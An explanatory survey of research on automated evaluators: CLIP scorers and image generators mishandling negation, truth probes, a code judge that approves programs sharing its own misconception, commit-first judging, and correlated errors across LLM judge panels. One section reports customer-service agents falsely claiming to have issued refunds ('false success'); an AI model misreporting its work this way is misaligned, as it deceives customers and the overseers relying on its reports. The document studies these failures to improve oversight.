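"A street with cars" and "a street with no cars" differ by one word. A model that matches pictures to text using only the content words in the text treats both as descriptions of a street with cars. Training on captions does little to correct this, because captions rarely mention what is absent.

Suppose such a scorer gives 0.7 to a street with cars and 0.6 to an empty street, whichever of the two prompts it receives. The prompt is "a street with no cars", and half of the generator's pictures show no cars. According to the odds formula derived earlier, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct picture by exp(−1), or about 0.37, which lowers the share of correct pictures from 50% to 27%. Under best-of-8, the user gets an empty street only if all eight pictures show one, which happens once in 256 tries.

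The same scorer trains the generator correctly on "a street with cars". Most prompts are affirmative, so a developer who looks only at average results could easily miss the problem.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared six similarity and reward scores with human labels for 600 generated images. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 100 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −100 when one reverses the other. On prompts with one positive statement, such as "a red cup", τ was between 20 and 49 for all six scores. On prompts with one negated statement, such as "a non-red cup", it fell to between −11 and 3 for CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore and a version of CLIP trained on negation, and to −22 for BLIPScore. Only HPSv2 stayed clearly positive, at 21.

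Each of these figures is based on 90 images and could be off by about 16 points. Most of the scorers therefore gave little or no useful signal, and the evidence for a reversed signal is weaker. The human labelers also gave credit for the cup, which a scorer can detect without processing "non", so the scorers probably rank the negated detail alone less well than these figures suggest.

### NegBench

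*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, the best-known test of negation in CLIP-style models. The benchmark has 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, the researchers list objects that are present and objects that are plausible but absent, and use both lists to write captions.

In one task, a model searches a collection for the picture that fits a caption such as "a beach with no people". CLIP placed the right photograph among its top five for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of captions with an added negation. The drop is fairly small, probably because the rest of the caption is often enough to find the picture.

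The other task is multiple choice, with four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny. CLIP scored highest on photographs from MS-COCO, at 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On another set of photographs, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption affirmed something and 3% of the time when it only denied something.

A score of 3% is far below chance, so CLIP must have systematically favored the wrong captions. For a picture of a dog, the right answer might be "this image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "this image does not include a dog". The wrong caption matches the picture better if the model ignores "not". Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency *affirmation bias*. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

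Two medical versions of CLIP had the same weakness. They were 16 and 33 percentage points less accurate at deciding whether an X-ray did or did not show a lung opacity than at choosing between two named conditions.

### What CLIP does with the word "no"

CLIP's text encoder registers negation. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) tested CLIP on pairs of captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose the right caption for a picture about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

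To find where the encoder processes negation, they ran it on the plain caption but replaced the activation at one layer and word position with the one from the negated caption. They then measured how much of the difference between the two captions' scores this change reproduced. In cases that CLIP got right, the information about negation stayed at the word "no" for the first three layers, then moved around the fourth to the end of the sentence, where CLIP forms the embedding.

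A few of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between words, responded strongly to "no". The response was just as strong when CLIP chose the wrong caption, so a failure to attend to the word doesn't explain the mistakes. Some errors may come from how CLIP processes the image. CLIP was right 85% of the time when the object in question filled at least a tenth of the picture.

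In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the encoder's activations for 4,000 captions and their negated versions. The classifier distinguished the two at least 99% of the time. Its task is easier than the scorer's, because it only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, while the scorer also has to identify what the negation applies to.

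The information was still partly usable. Sammani and colleagues shifted CLIP's activations in the direction the classifier had learned, without retraining the model, and tested the modified version on 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The top-ranked picture was right 54% of the time, up from 45%. CLIP thus handles negation similarly to colour, in that the text encoder separates inputs that the final comparison with the picture largely treats as the same.

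### Training on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's handling of negation with more training data. A language model proposed objects that might be absent from each of about ten million pictures, a detector confirmed that they were absent, and the language model wrote some 30 million captions that mentioned their absence.

After training on these captions, CLIP found the right picture for 57.8% of negated captions, up from 48.0%. But training on the pictures' original captions raised the figure to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on negation. Multiple choice gives better evidence, because accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.3% with the negated captions but fell to 34.7% with the original ones. Adding wrong captions that the model had to reject raised accuracy further, to 54.4%, but made ordinary search about 4 points worse than with the negated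 captions alone.

Sammani and colleagues re-examined Alhamoud and colleagues' version of CLIP, along with the original CLIP and NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained on reordered captions. For each negated caption, they used Qwen3-VL to judge whether the top-ranked picture was relevant and did not contain the object the caption excluded. The picture met both conditions 40% of the time for the original CLIP, 44% for Alhamoud and colleagues' version, and 53% for NegCLIP.

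NegCLIP leads almost entirely because it finds relevant pictures more often. Among the relevant pictures each model found, the forbidden object was absent from 85% for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for Alhamoud and colleagues' model. Even CLIP's figure is high because many pictures lack the forbidden object by chance.

The third model, ConCLIP, has a different problem. Its developers trained it on negated captions written from a template, and it learned to give nearly all negated captions the same embedding. It therefore separates negated captions from plain ones but conflates "no dogs" with "no cars". On the 900 short queries, its top-ranked picture was right only 31% of the time, well below the original CLIP.

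### Image generators in 2026

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven openly available image generators on 4,800 prompts, using an object detector and other specialised models to check each requirement. A picture for "a non-red cup" had to contain a cup, so a generator could not pass by leaving the cup out.

Nine of the eleven generators did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. The drop was largest for colour, where average accuracy fell from 85% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Nine of the test's ten colours would have satisfied the second prompt, so a generator that picked colours at random would have done much better. Naming a colour apparently makes the generator more likely to use it, even after "non". The drop was under 3 points for prompts about whether two objects were near each other or far apart. Across all prompts,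 41.5% of the failed statements failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden.

Replacing the text encoder helped very little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 14.5% overall with its usual CLIP encoder and 14.9% with one trained on negation, although the two runs also used slightly different guidance settings.

Some closed image generators handle negation better than open ones. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares images generated from pairs of prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". The score is how strongly the lamp appears in the first image minus how strongly it appears in the second, so a perfect generator would get 1. On the same 1,200 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open generators averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had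 a similar lead, while Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

The order of the generators is more informative than the size of their scores, because the measure combines three automatic detectors and the score from one of them, CLIP, hardly changed between the two pictures, even though it received only positive descriptions like "lamp". People who looked at pictures from two of the open generators still saw the negated thing in 87% of the relevant pictures, which confirms the problem. Nobody checked the closed generators' pictures this way, and neither benchmark includes a closed generator released in 2026, so we don't know how often the best ones now get negation right.

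### Asking a judge about something absent

Early vision-language models often overlooked "not" in a question. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) negated questions about pictures to produce ones such as "Who did not write this book?", each with two possible answers. The best of 20 models fell from 92% on the original questions to 73% on the negated ones, while people scored 89%. In some model families, medium-sized models did worse than small ones. A model that overlooks "not" answers incorrectly whenever it knows the answer to the original question, so learning more can increase its errors until it also learns to handle negation.

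Newer open models judge absence well if the question is phrased positively. To check a picture of "a non-wooden bench", Elfatairy and colleagues asked each judge either "Is the bench wooden?", expecting "no", or "Is the bench non-wooden?", expecting "yes". The table gives J (as before, the acceptance rate for right cases minus the rate for wrong ones) on the negated statements, calculated from their results. The last column shows how often the answer changed between the two wordings, as it always should.

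| Judge | J, positive question | J, negated question | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.61 | 0.43 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.55 | 0.28 | 62.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.54 | 0.19 | 51.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 | 0.22 | 40.7% |

When asked positive questions, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with the annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other. The main difficulty for strong open models is now the wording of the question rather than detecting a forbidden property. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84% of violations with the positive question and only 36% with the negated one. A developer can avoid most of this loss by asking whether the forbidden thing is present and reversing the answer.

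Many scoring methods instead give the judge the whole prompt, including "non", and ask whether the picture matches it. Using the whole prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with the annotators on whole images from 74 to 48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### Language models

Language models showed this problem earlier. Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, often completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

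Later models can still get negated prompts wrong even though negation affects their predictions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to a right and a wrong next word. Most models were almost perfect on plain prompts and much worse on negated ones. Adding the negation consistently shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change which word was more likely.

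Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar weakness in recent models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, negated them (e.g. "What is not the capital of Spain?"), and counted how often the model repeated its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model repeated its answer in 61% of cases and the largest in 37%.

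In the open models examined internally, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthened a favoured alternative of the same kind ("Paris"). When a model was very confident of the original answer, the weakening was often not enough to suppress it. This fits *NegVQA*, where knowing the original answer could also make errors more likely.

Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, so the result is weak evidence that these models would misread an ordinary sentence such as "the patient does not have pneumonia".

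Evidence about models that judge text is thinner. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a judge pairs of medical answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 38% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the judge changed its verdict in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about strong judges. Another small model wrote the reversed texts, some of which may have been faulty. None of these studies tests a text reward model, so it remains open how well reward models separate "the drug is safe" from "the drug is not safe".

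### Truth probes

A developer might try to avoid the wording problem by reading a model's activations instead of its answers. A *truth probe*, usually linear, learns to distinguish true statements from false ones using these activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes that worked on plain statements could fail on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

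t × g + t × p × s

where g and s are two directions in the space of activations. In plain statements p is always +1, so a probe trained only on those cannot separate the two directions and learns their sum, g + s. If g and s are at right angles, its reading on a negated statement is t × (|g|² − |s|²). With |g| = 1 and |s| = 2, the probe reads 5t on plain statements and −3t on negated ones, so it classifies every negated statement wrongly. Training the probe on both kinds of statement lets it isolate g and largely removes this error.

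### A claim and its negation as a test pair

A judge's handling of negation is easier to test than its counting, because exactly one of "there are cars in this picture" and "there are no cars in this picture" is true. If the judge gives both the same answer, a developer knows one answer is wrong without looking at the picture. Counts don't allow the same check, because "there are four apples" and "there are five apples" can both be false. Negations are also easy to write, whereas MultiMon had to search billions of caption pairs for useful contrasts.

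The test also works with probabilities, because the judge's probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. In Elfatairy and colleagues' study, the sum was off by an average of 0.23 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which mostly repeated its first answer.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. VQAScore was the most consistent judge in that study, changing its answer with the wording 80% of the time, but even with positive questions it was right about only 61% of the negated statements. If a generator draws an unwanted car that the judge does not detect, the judge can answer both questions consistently and still approve the picture. Pairs of opposite claims can still help bound how often two models make the same mistake, even when nobody knows the correct answers.

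## A code judge that holds the same misconception as the code it grades

A judge can find the exact line that makes a program wrong and still give the program full marks if it mistakes that line for correct code. Gozel (2026) documents such a case in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, with one Anthropic model writing Python and another grading it.

### Selecting programs by score

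Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks in batches of eight. Claude Opus 4.8 graded them using G-Eval, a judging template from the popular testing package DeepEval. Gozel configured it as the documentation recommends. Half of a program's score came from the visible tests it passed and half from the judge's mark. The two highest-scoring programs from each batch became the starting point for the next. Each task had two runs of twelve batches, or 96 programs per run. This is best-of-N selection repeated in rounds, with no jailbreaks or hidden instructions to the judge.

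A second set of tests, not used for selection, served as the held-out check. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 and failed the held-out check. A program that passes every visible test gets 0.5 from those tests, so it reaches 0.8 if the judge gives it at least 0.6 out of 1.

### Two intervals that do not touch

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) share the number 2, so they become (1, 3). The intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate, because neither covers the numbers between 2 and 3.

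A typical solution sorts the intervals and compares the start of each one with the end of the one before. It should merge them if `current_start <= last_end`. The winning program used this condition instead:

`current_start <= last_end + 1`

On the input [(1, 2), (3, 4)], `last_end` is 2 and `current_start` is 3. The program should check whether 3 is at most 2, which is false. It instead checks whether 3 is at most 3, which is true, so it returns [(1, 4)]. The mistake is a natural one, since the page ranges 1–2 and 3–4 would join up.

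Opus 4.8 gave this program a perfect mark. It wrote that the program "correctly handles touching intervals via the current_start <= last_end + 1 condition", and it named (1, 2) and (3, 4) as intervals that should merge. So the judge correctly worked out what the line does but was wrong about what the task required.

The visible tests couldn't correct the mistake because their only test of touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which both conditions handle correctly. The judge wrongly approved 90 of the 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second. The average score in the last batch was 0.97 in the first run and 0.96 in the second. Scores already diverged from correctness in the first batch, so selection only had to preserve a mistake that Sonnet 5 tended to make, without searching for a weakness in the judge.

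On the second task, parsing durations written as text, the judge wrongly approved 37 and 41 programs, but by the last batch all the programs were correct. On the other two tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct code from the start, so the judge had no errors to miss.

### Making the judge answer first

One defence is *commit-first judging*, in which the judge solves the task and commits to its own answer before comparing the candidate with it. The judge accepts the candidate if the two match.

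*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics. A small Qwen3 model answered questions, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The same model solved 93% of the questions when it could reason, so it had the ability to catch the errors as a judge.

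The usual prompt did not elicit that ability. Even when instructed to recompute the answer itself, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, although it could see the candidate's answer throughout.

Zhou also derives a limit on the errors that remain. Suppose the candidate doesn't influence the judge's own answer. Then the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently arrives at the same wrong answer, which can't happen on a question that it solves correctly. So

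share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those questions that the judge solves

In Zhou's experiment this limit was 7%. The measured rate was lower, presumably because the judge's rare mistakes seldom produced the same number as the candidate's.

A judge that uses exact matching accepts only solutions that match the answer it has committed to. Let J be its acceptance rate for right solutions minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the judge's answer is right, it accepts every right solution and no wrong one, so J is 1. If its answer is wrong, it accepts no right solutions and perhaps some wrong ones, so J is zero or negative. Using the judge to select solutions then either doesn't help or favours those that share its mistake.

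Zhou found signs of this in code. Each judge chose among 16 programs per problem, and Zhou compared the share of chosen programs that the judge approved with the share that worked. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing to its own solution first narrowed the difference from 38 to 23 percentage points. The difference grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

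Gozel repeated the Python experiment with commit-first judging, in which the judge, Opus 4.8, solved each task once before any grading began. On interval merging, the number of wrongly approved programs fell to 0 of 96 in both runs, and the final programs were all correct. On duration parsing, the number rose from 37 and 41 without commit-first judging to 50 and 75 with it. The judge's own parser accepted malformed text, so a correct parser could lose marks for rejecting that text.

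One of the duration runs recovered, and its last batch passed 95.8% of the held-out tests. The other ended at 66.7% with an average score of 0.99. The judge's own solution also passed 66.7%, and Gozel suggests that the programs in this run had converged on the judge's mistake. That is possible, but the task had only three held-out tests. Each program therefore had only four possible pass rates, and two sets of imperfect programs could easily match by chance.

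Few developers seem to use the defence. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none has the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate. Nine instruct the judge to reason step by step but show it the candidate at the same time, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine contain the same typographical error, so they evidently come from one prompt.

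### Having the judge solve the task

Gozel also asked each judge to solve each task three times and scored the solutions on the held-out tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The table shows the results next to the number of wrongly approved programs.

| Task and judge | Judge's correct solutions | Wrongly approved, usual judging | Wrongly approved, commit-first |
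|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Intervals, Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Durations, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Opus 4.8's failed solutions to the interval task contained variants of the same misconception about touching intervals. This is the best evidence that the writer and the judge shared a gap and the judge had not simply skimmed the code. Haiku 4.5 solved the task every time and approved only 4 faulty programs out of 96. The more expensive model was the worse judge here, so a model's general strength is a poor predictor of whether it can grade a particular task.

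The test explains the results well after the fact but is weaker as a forecast. A developer who saw Opus 4.8 solve the interval task once in three tries would have expected commit-first judging to fail there more often than not, but it worked because the judge happened to commit to a correct solution. One success in three is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Scoring the answer the judge has committed to is more informative than estimating how often the judge would succeed.

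The test also needs held-out checks, and a developer who has them for a task could apply them to the candidates directly. The test saves work only if a judge's performance on a few checked tasks carries over to similar tasks without checks. It is unclear how similar the tasks would have to be, since Opus 4.8 did well on two of these four small Python tasks and badly on the other two.

The experiment covers only four tasks, with two runs each, and only two of the tasks showed any effect. Haiku 4.5 had a single run. The 96 programs in a run descend from one another, so they amount to far fewer than 96 independent cases. Both models come from one developer, and without a judge from another company we can't tell whether that matters. The rule Gozel set in advance for admitting tasks would have excluded all four. Two of the held-out tests required something the task descriptions didn't ask for,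 though removing them doesn't change any count of wrongly approved programs. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the run records so that others can recompute the results.

### Grading what a judge cannot solve

A larger study of written answers supports the link between solving and judging. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark, and had experts mark 1,200 responses from six language models as right or wrong. Judges then had to pick the correct response from a pair. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

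Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its κ fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. This resembles commit-first judging, except that the judge still gives an overall verdict and doesn't have to follow a strict match.

A correct reference restored much of the agreement on questions the judge couldn't answer, so most of the problem was probably that the judge didn't know the answer, though those questions might also be harder to grade for other reasons, such as subtler errors in the responses. A small model with an expert's reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

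A wrong reference can make a judge worse than having no reference. In one comparison, κ was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to be wrong. This fits the duration task, where a judge with a wrong answer of its own did worse than a judge that hadn't committed to an answer. Model-written references therefore need checking. Of the 40 reference answers by GPT-4 that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

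These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger ones can answer more questions, but there is evidence of the same limit on harder material. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models derived their answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry or took invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits a few cases. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions by three frontier models. Judges from the same three model families then voted on each solution, with no model grading its own work.

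The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. They caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

Catching such a shortcut can take as much knowledge as solving the problem. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this is 81% thallium by mass, as the problem stated, and stopped. The problem was meant to test whether the model could rule out the alternatives. To check this, a judge has to calculate the figures for other thallium salts itself. Ren and colleagues conclude that judges miss shortcuts on problems they cannot solve themselves, and that errors of this kind dominate in chemistry and physics.

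Some of their examples suggest a different cause. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, although the number is 23² × 1867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that it was false. A frontier model can surely divide by 23, so the judge probably skipped a check it could easily have done. Requiring it to do the calculation might have been enough to catch the error.

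### Judging an answer without its source

A judge can also miss an error it is capable of detecting if it isn't shown the relevant text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but the same judge reported the error when it also saw the passages.

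If the judge isn't shown the passages, its input is the same whether or not they contain a price. By Mahran's argument, it must then give the same verdict in both cases, and a more capable judge would have to do the same.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 400 answers in which annotators had marked 562 errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 514 of the errors when it saw the source text and 366 when it didn't. These figures depend on how the judge's complaints are matched to the marked errors, which a small language model did here. Under a stricter rule, which looked for overlap between the marked error and the text the judge quoted, the judge found 92% of the errors with the source and 95% without it. The stricter rule is also flawed, because a judge can satisfy it by quoting most of the answer without locating the error.

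A second dataset avoids the matching problem, because the judge only has to classify each claim as supported or unsupported. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so chance is 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a better model improved accuracy much less than supplying the document.

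Given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised somewhat more false alarms.

A correct reference answer can make a judge less accurate. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy was 76.9%. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered it to 61.8%, because the judge began to reject true statements that the person's summary had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

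Kumar and colleagues also found that showing the judge the question, but not the source, could make it worse. It rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suggest that the question led the judge to guess the answer and grade against its guess. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

Revising answers in response to such a judge's complaints can make them worse. In one experiment, a program checked answers against a list of constraints, and the original answers satisfied 84% of them. After the models revised their answers using feedback from a judge that saw neither the constraints nor the request, the figure was 70%. When the models were told only to revise, it was 87%.

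### Agents that falsely report success

More information about the task doesn't always help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies AI agents that handle simulated customer-service requests. Sometimes an agent tells the customer it has issued a refund when the database shows none. Advani calls this *false success* and tests whether five language-model judges can tell it from real success by reading the record of the conversation and the agent's actions.

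The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result across five sets of instructions was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's closing message. Advani then gave three of the judges the full task specification, including requirements the agent hadn't seen, and the best result was 0.632.

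Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it. The comparison is slightly biased against the specification, because the 0.640 came from a version without the closing message. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.576 with the ordinary instructions, so the specification may have helped slightly. But each score is based on about 200 conversations and could be off by 0.08, and none of the judges became reliable.

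The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated conversations as more successful when the agent ended with a confident statement such as "successfully updated", whatever the outcome. In a second benchmark, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they seemed to treat a longer list as evidence of success.

The judges couldn't see the database, so some evidence was still missing, but the conversations did contain useful signs of failure. Advani trained simple classifiers based on word counts on conversations with known outcomes, and they scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks. If a person reviewed the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the best classifier-based selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection. However, the classifiers depend on correct labels and on vocabulary specific to the business. They scored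 no better than 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

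## Nine language-model judges and their correlated errors

If one judge shares a misconception with the model it grades, a developer can add judges from other companies and let them vote. Voting removes only the errors that a minority of the judges make, and current language models have many errors in common.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of them right, and it has two conditions:

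- Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- The voters err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the probability that another is.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. With three voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

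Voters who never communicate are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that they can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Language models that grade an answer separately are in this position, since their developers train them on overlapping text in similar ways.

Suppose 80% of items are straightforward, and each judge is right on them with probability 0.8. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge is right on them with probability 0.2. The judges err independently within each kind of item. A single judge is then right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three judges 74%, and a majority vote of nine 79%. Adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 80%, because a large jury gets nearly every misleading item wrong. On those items, going from one judge to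 nine lowers accuracy from 20% to 2%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had relied on the same assumption. To make critical systems more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output most versions agreed on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other.

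In a million tests, six of the programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson caution that the result might not apply to other programs, and that voting can still help, though less than the theory predicts.

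### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine language-model judges are of one another. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "a man is playing a guitar" neither implies nor contradicts "the man is a professional musician". Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

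For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the error correlation, here written φ. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. To convert this into a number of votes, compare the panel with a smaller group of independent judges. If k judges have errors with the same variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of *effective votes*:

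n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the number of effective votes is 9/4.128, or 2.18. If φ stays the same, this number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges the developer adds. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel of judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and that panel was right about 94% of the time. This figure is so high partly because the task has three labels. Wrong votes can split between two of them, so the right label can win with only four of the nine votes.

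Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. SNLI is another inference task with three labels. In AlphaNLI, the judges pick which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench they pick the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | If judges were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
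| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge, and a developer without labels would not know which one to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, below the panel. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so voting was better there than picking a judge at random.

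All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). Nine equally accurate but independent judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. A developer who trusted only unanimous verdicts would set aside two thirds of the items and still accept a wrong label on about one in eleven of the rest.

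The judges saw the full premise and hypothesis, so they weren't missing evidence. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling more randomly left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of the shared errors may occur because the models apply the label "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did. On about half of the items that all nine judges got wrong, the panel chose "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items overall. Kohli's main prompt may have contributed, because it used the technical names of the labels instead of everyday phrases such as "definitely not true".

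Correlation can be even higher. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions about shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three votes equivalent to 1.03 effective votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time. By the formula for three voters, 64.9% implies that a single model was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

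### Why better vote-counting recovers so little

A developer could give more weight to the votes of better judges. Kohli tried this with weights based on each judge's accuracy, and accuracy on MNLI rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Calculating these weights also requires correct labels, which a developer would usually lack.

The Dawid–Skene method needs no labels, because it estimates the right answers and each judge's error patterns together from how the judges agree and disagree. But it assumes that the judges err independently given the right answer, so it counts shared mistakes as evidence for the wrong answer. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, more than either method closed on any other dataset.

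A third method accounted for the correlations and closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench. On AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%, so Kohli considers it too unstable to rely on.

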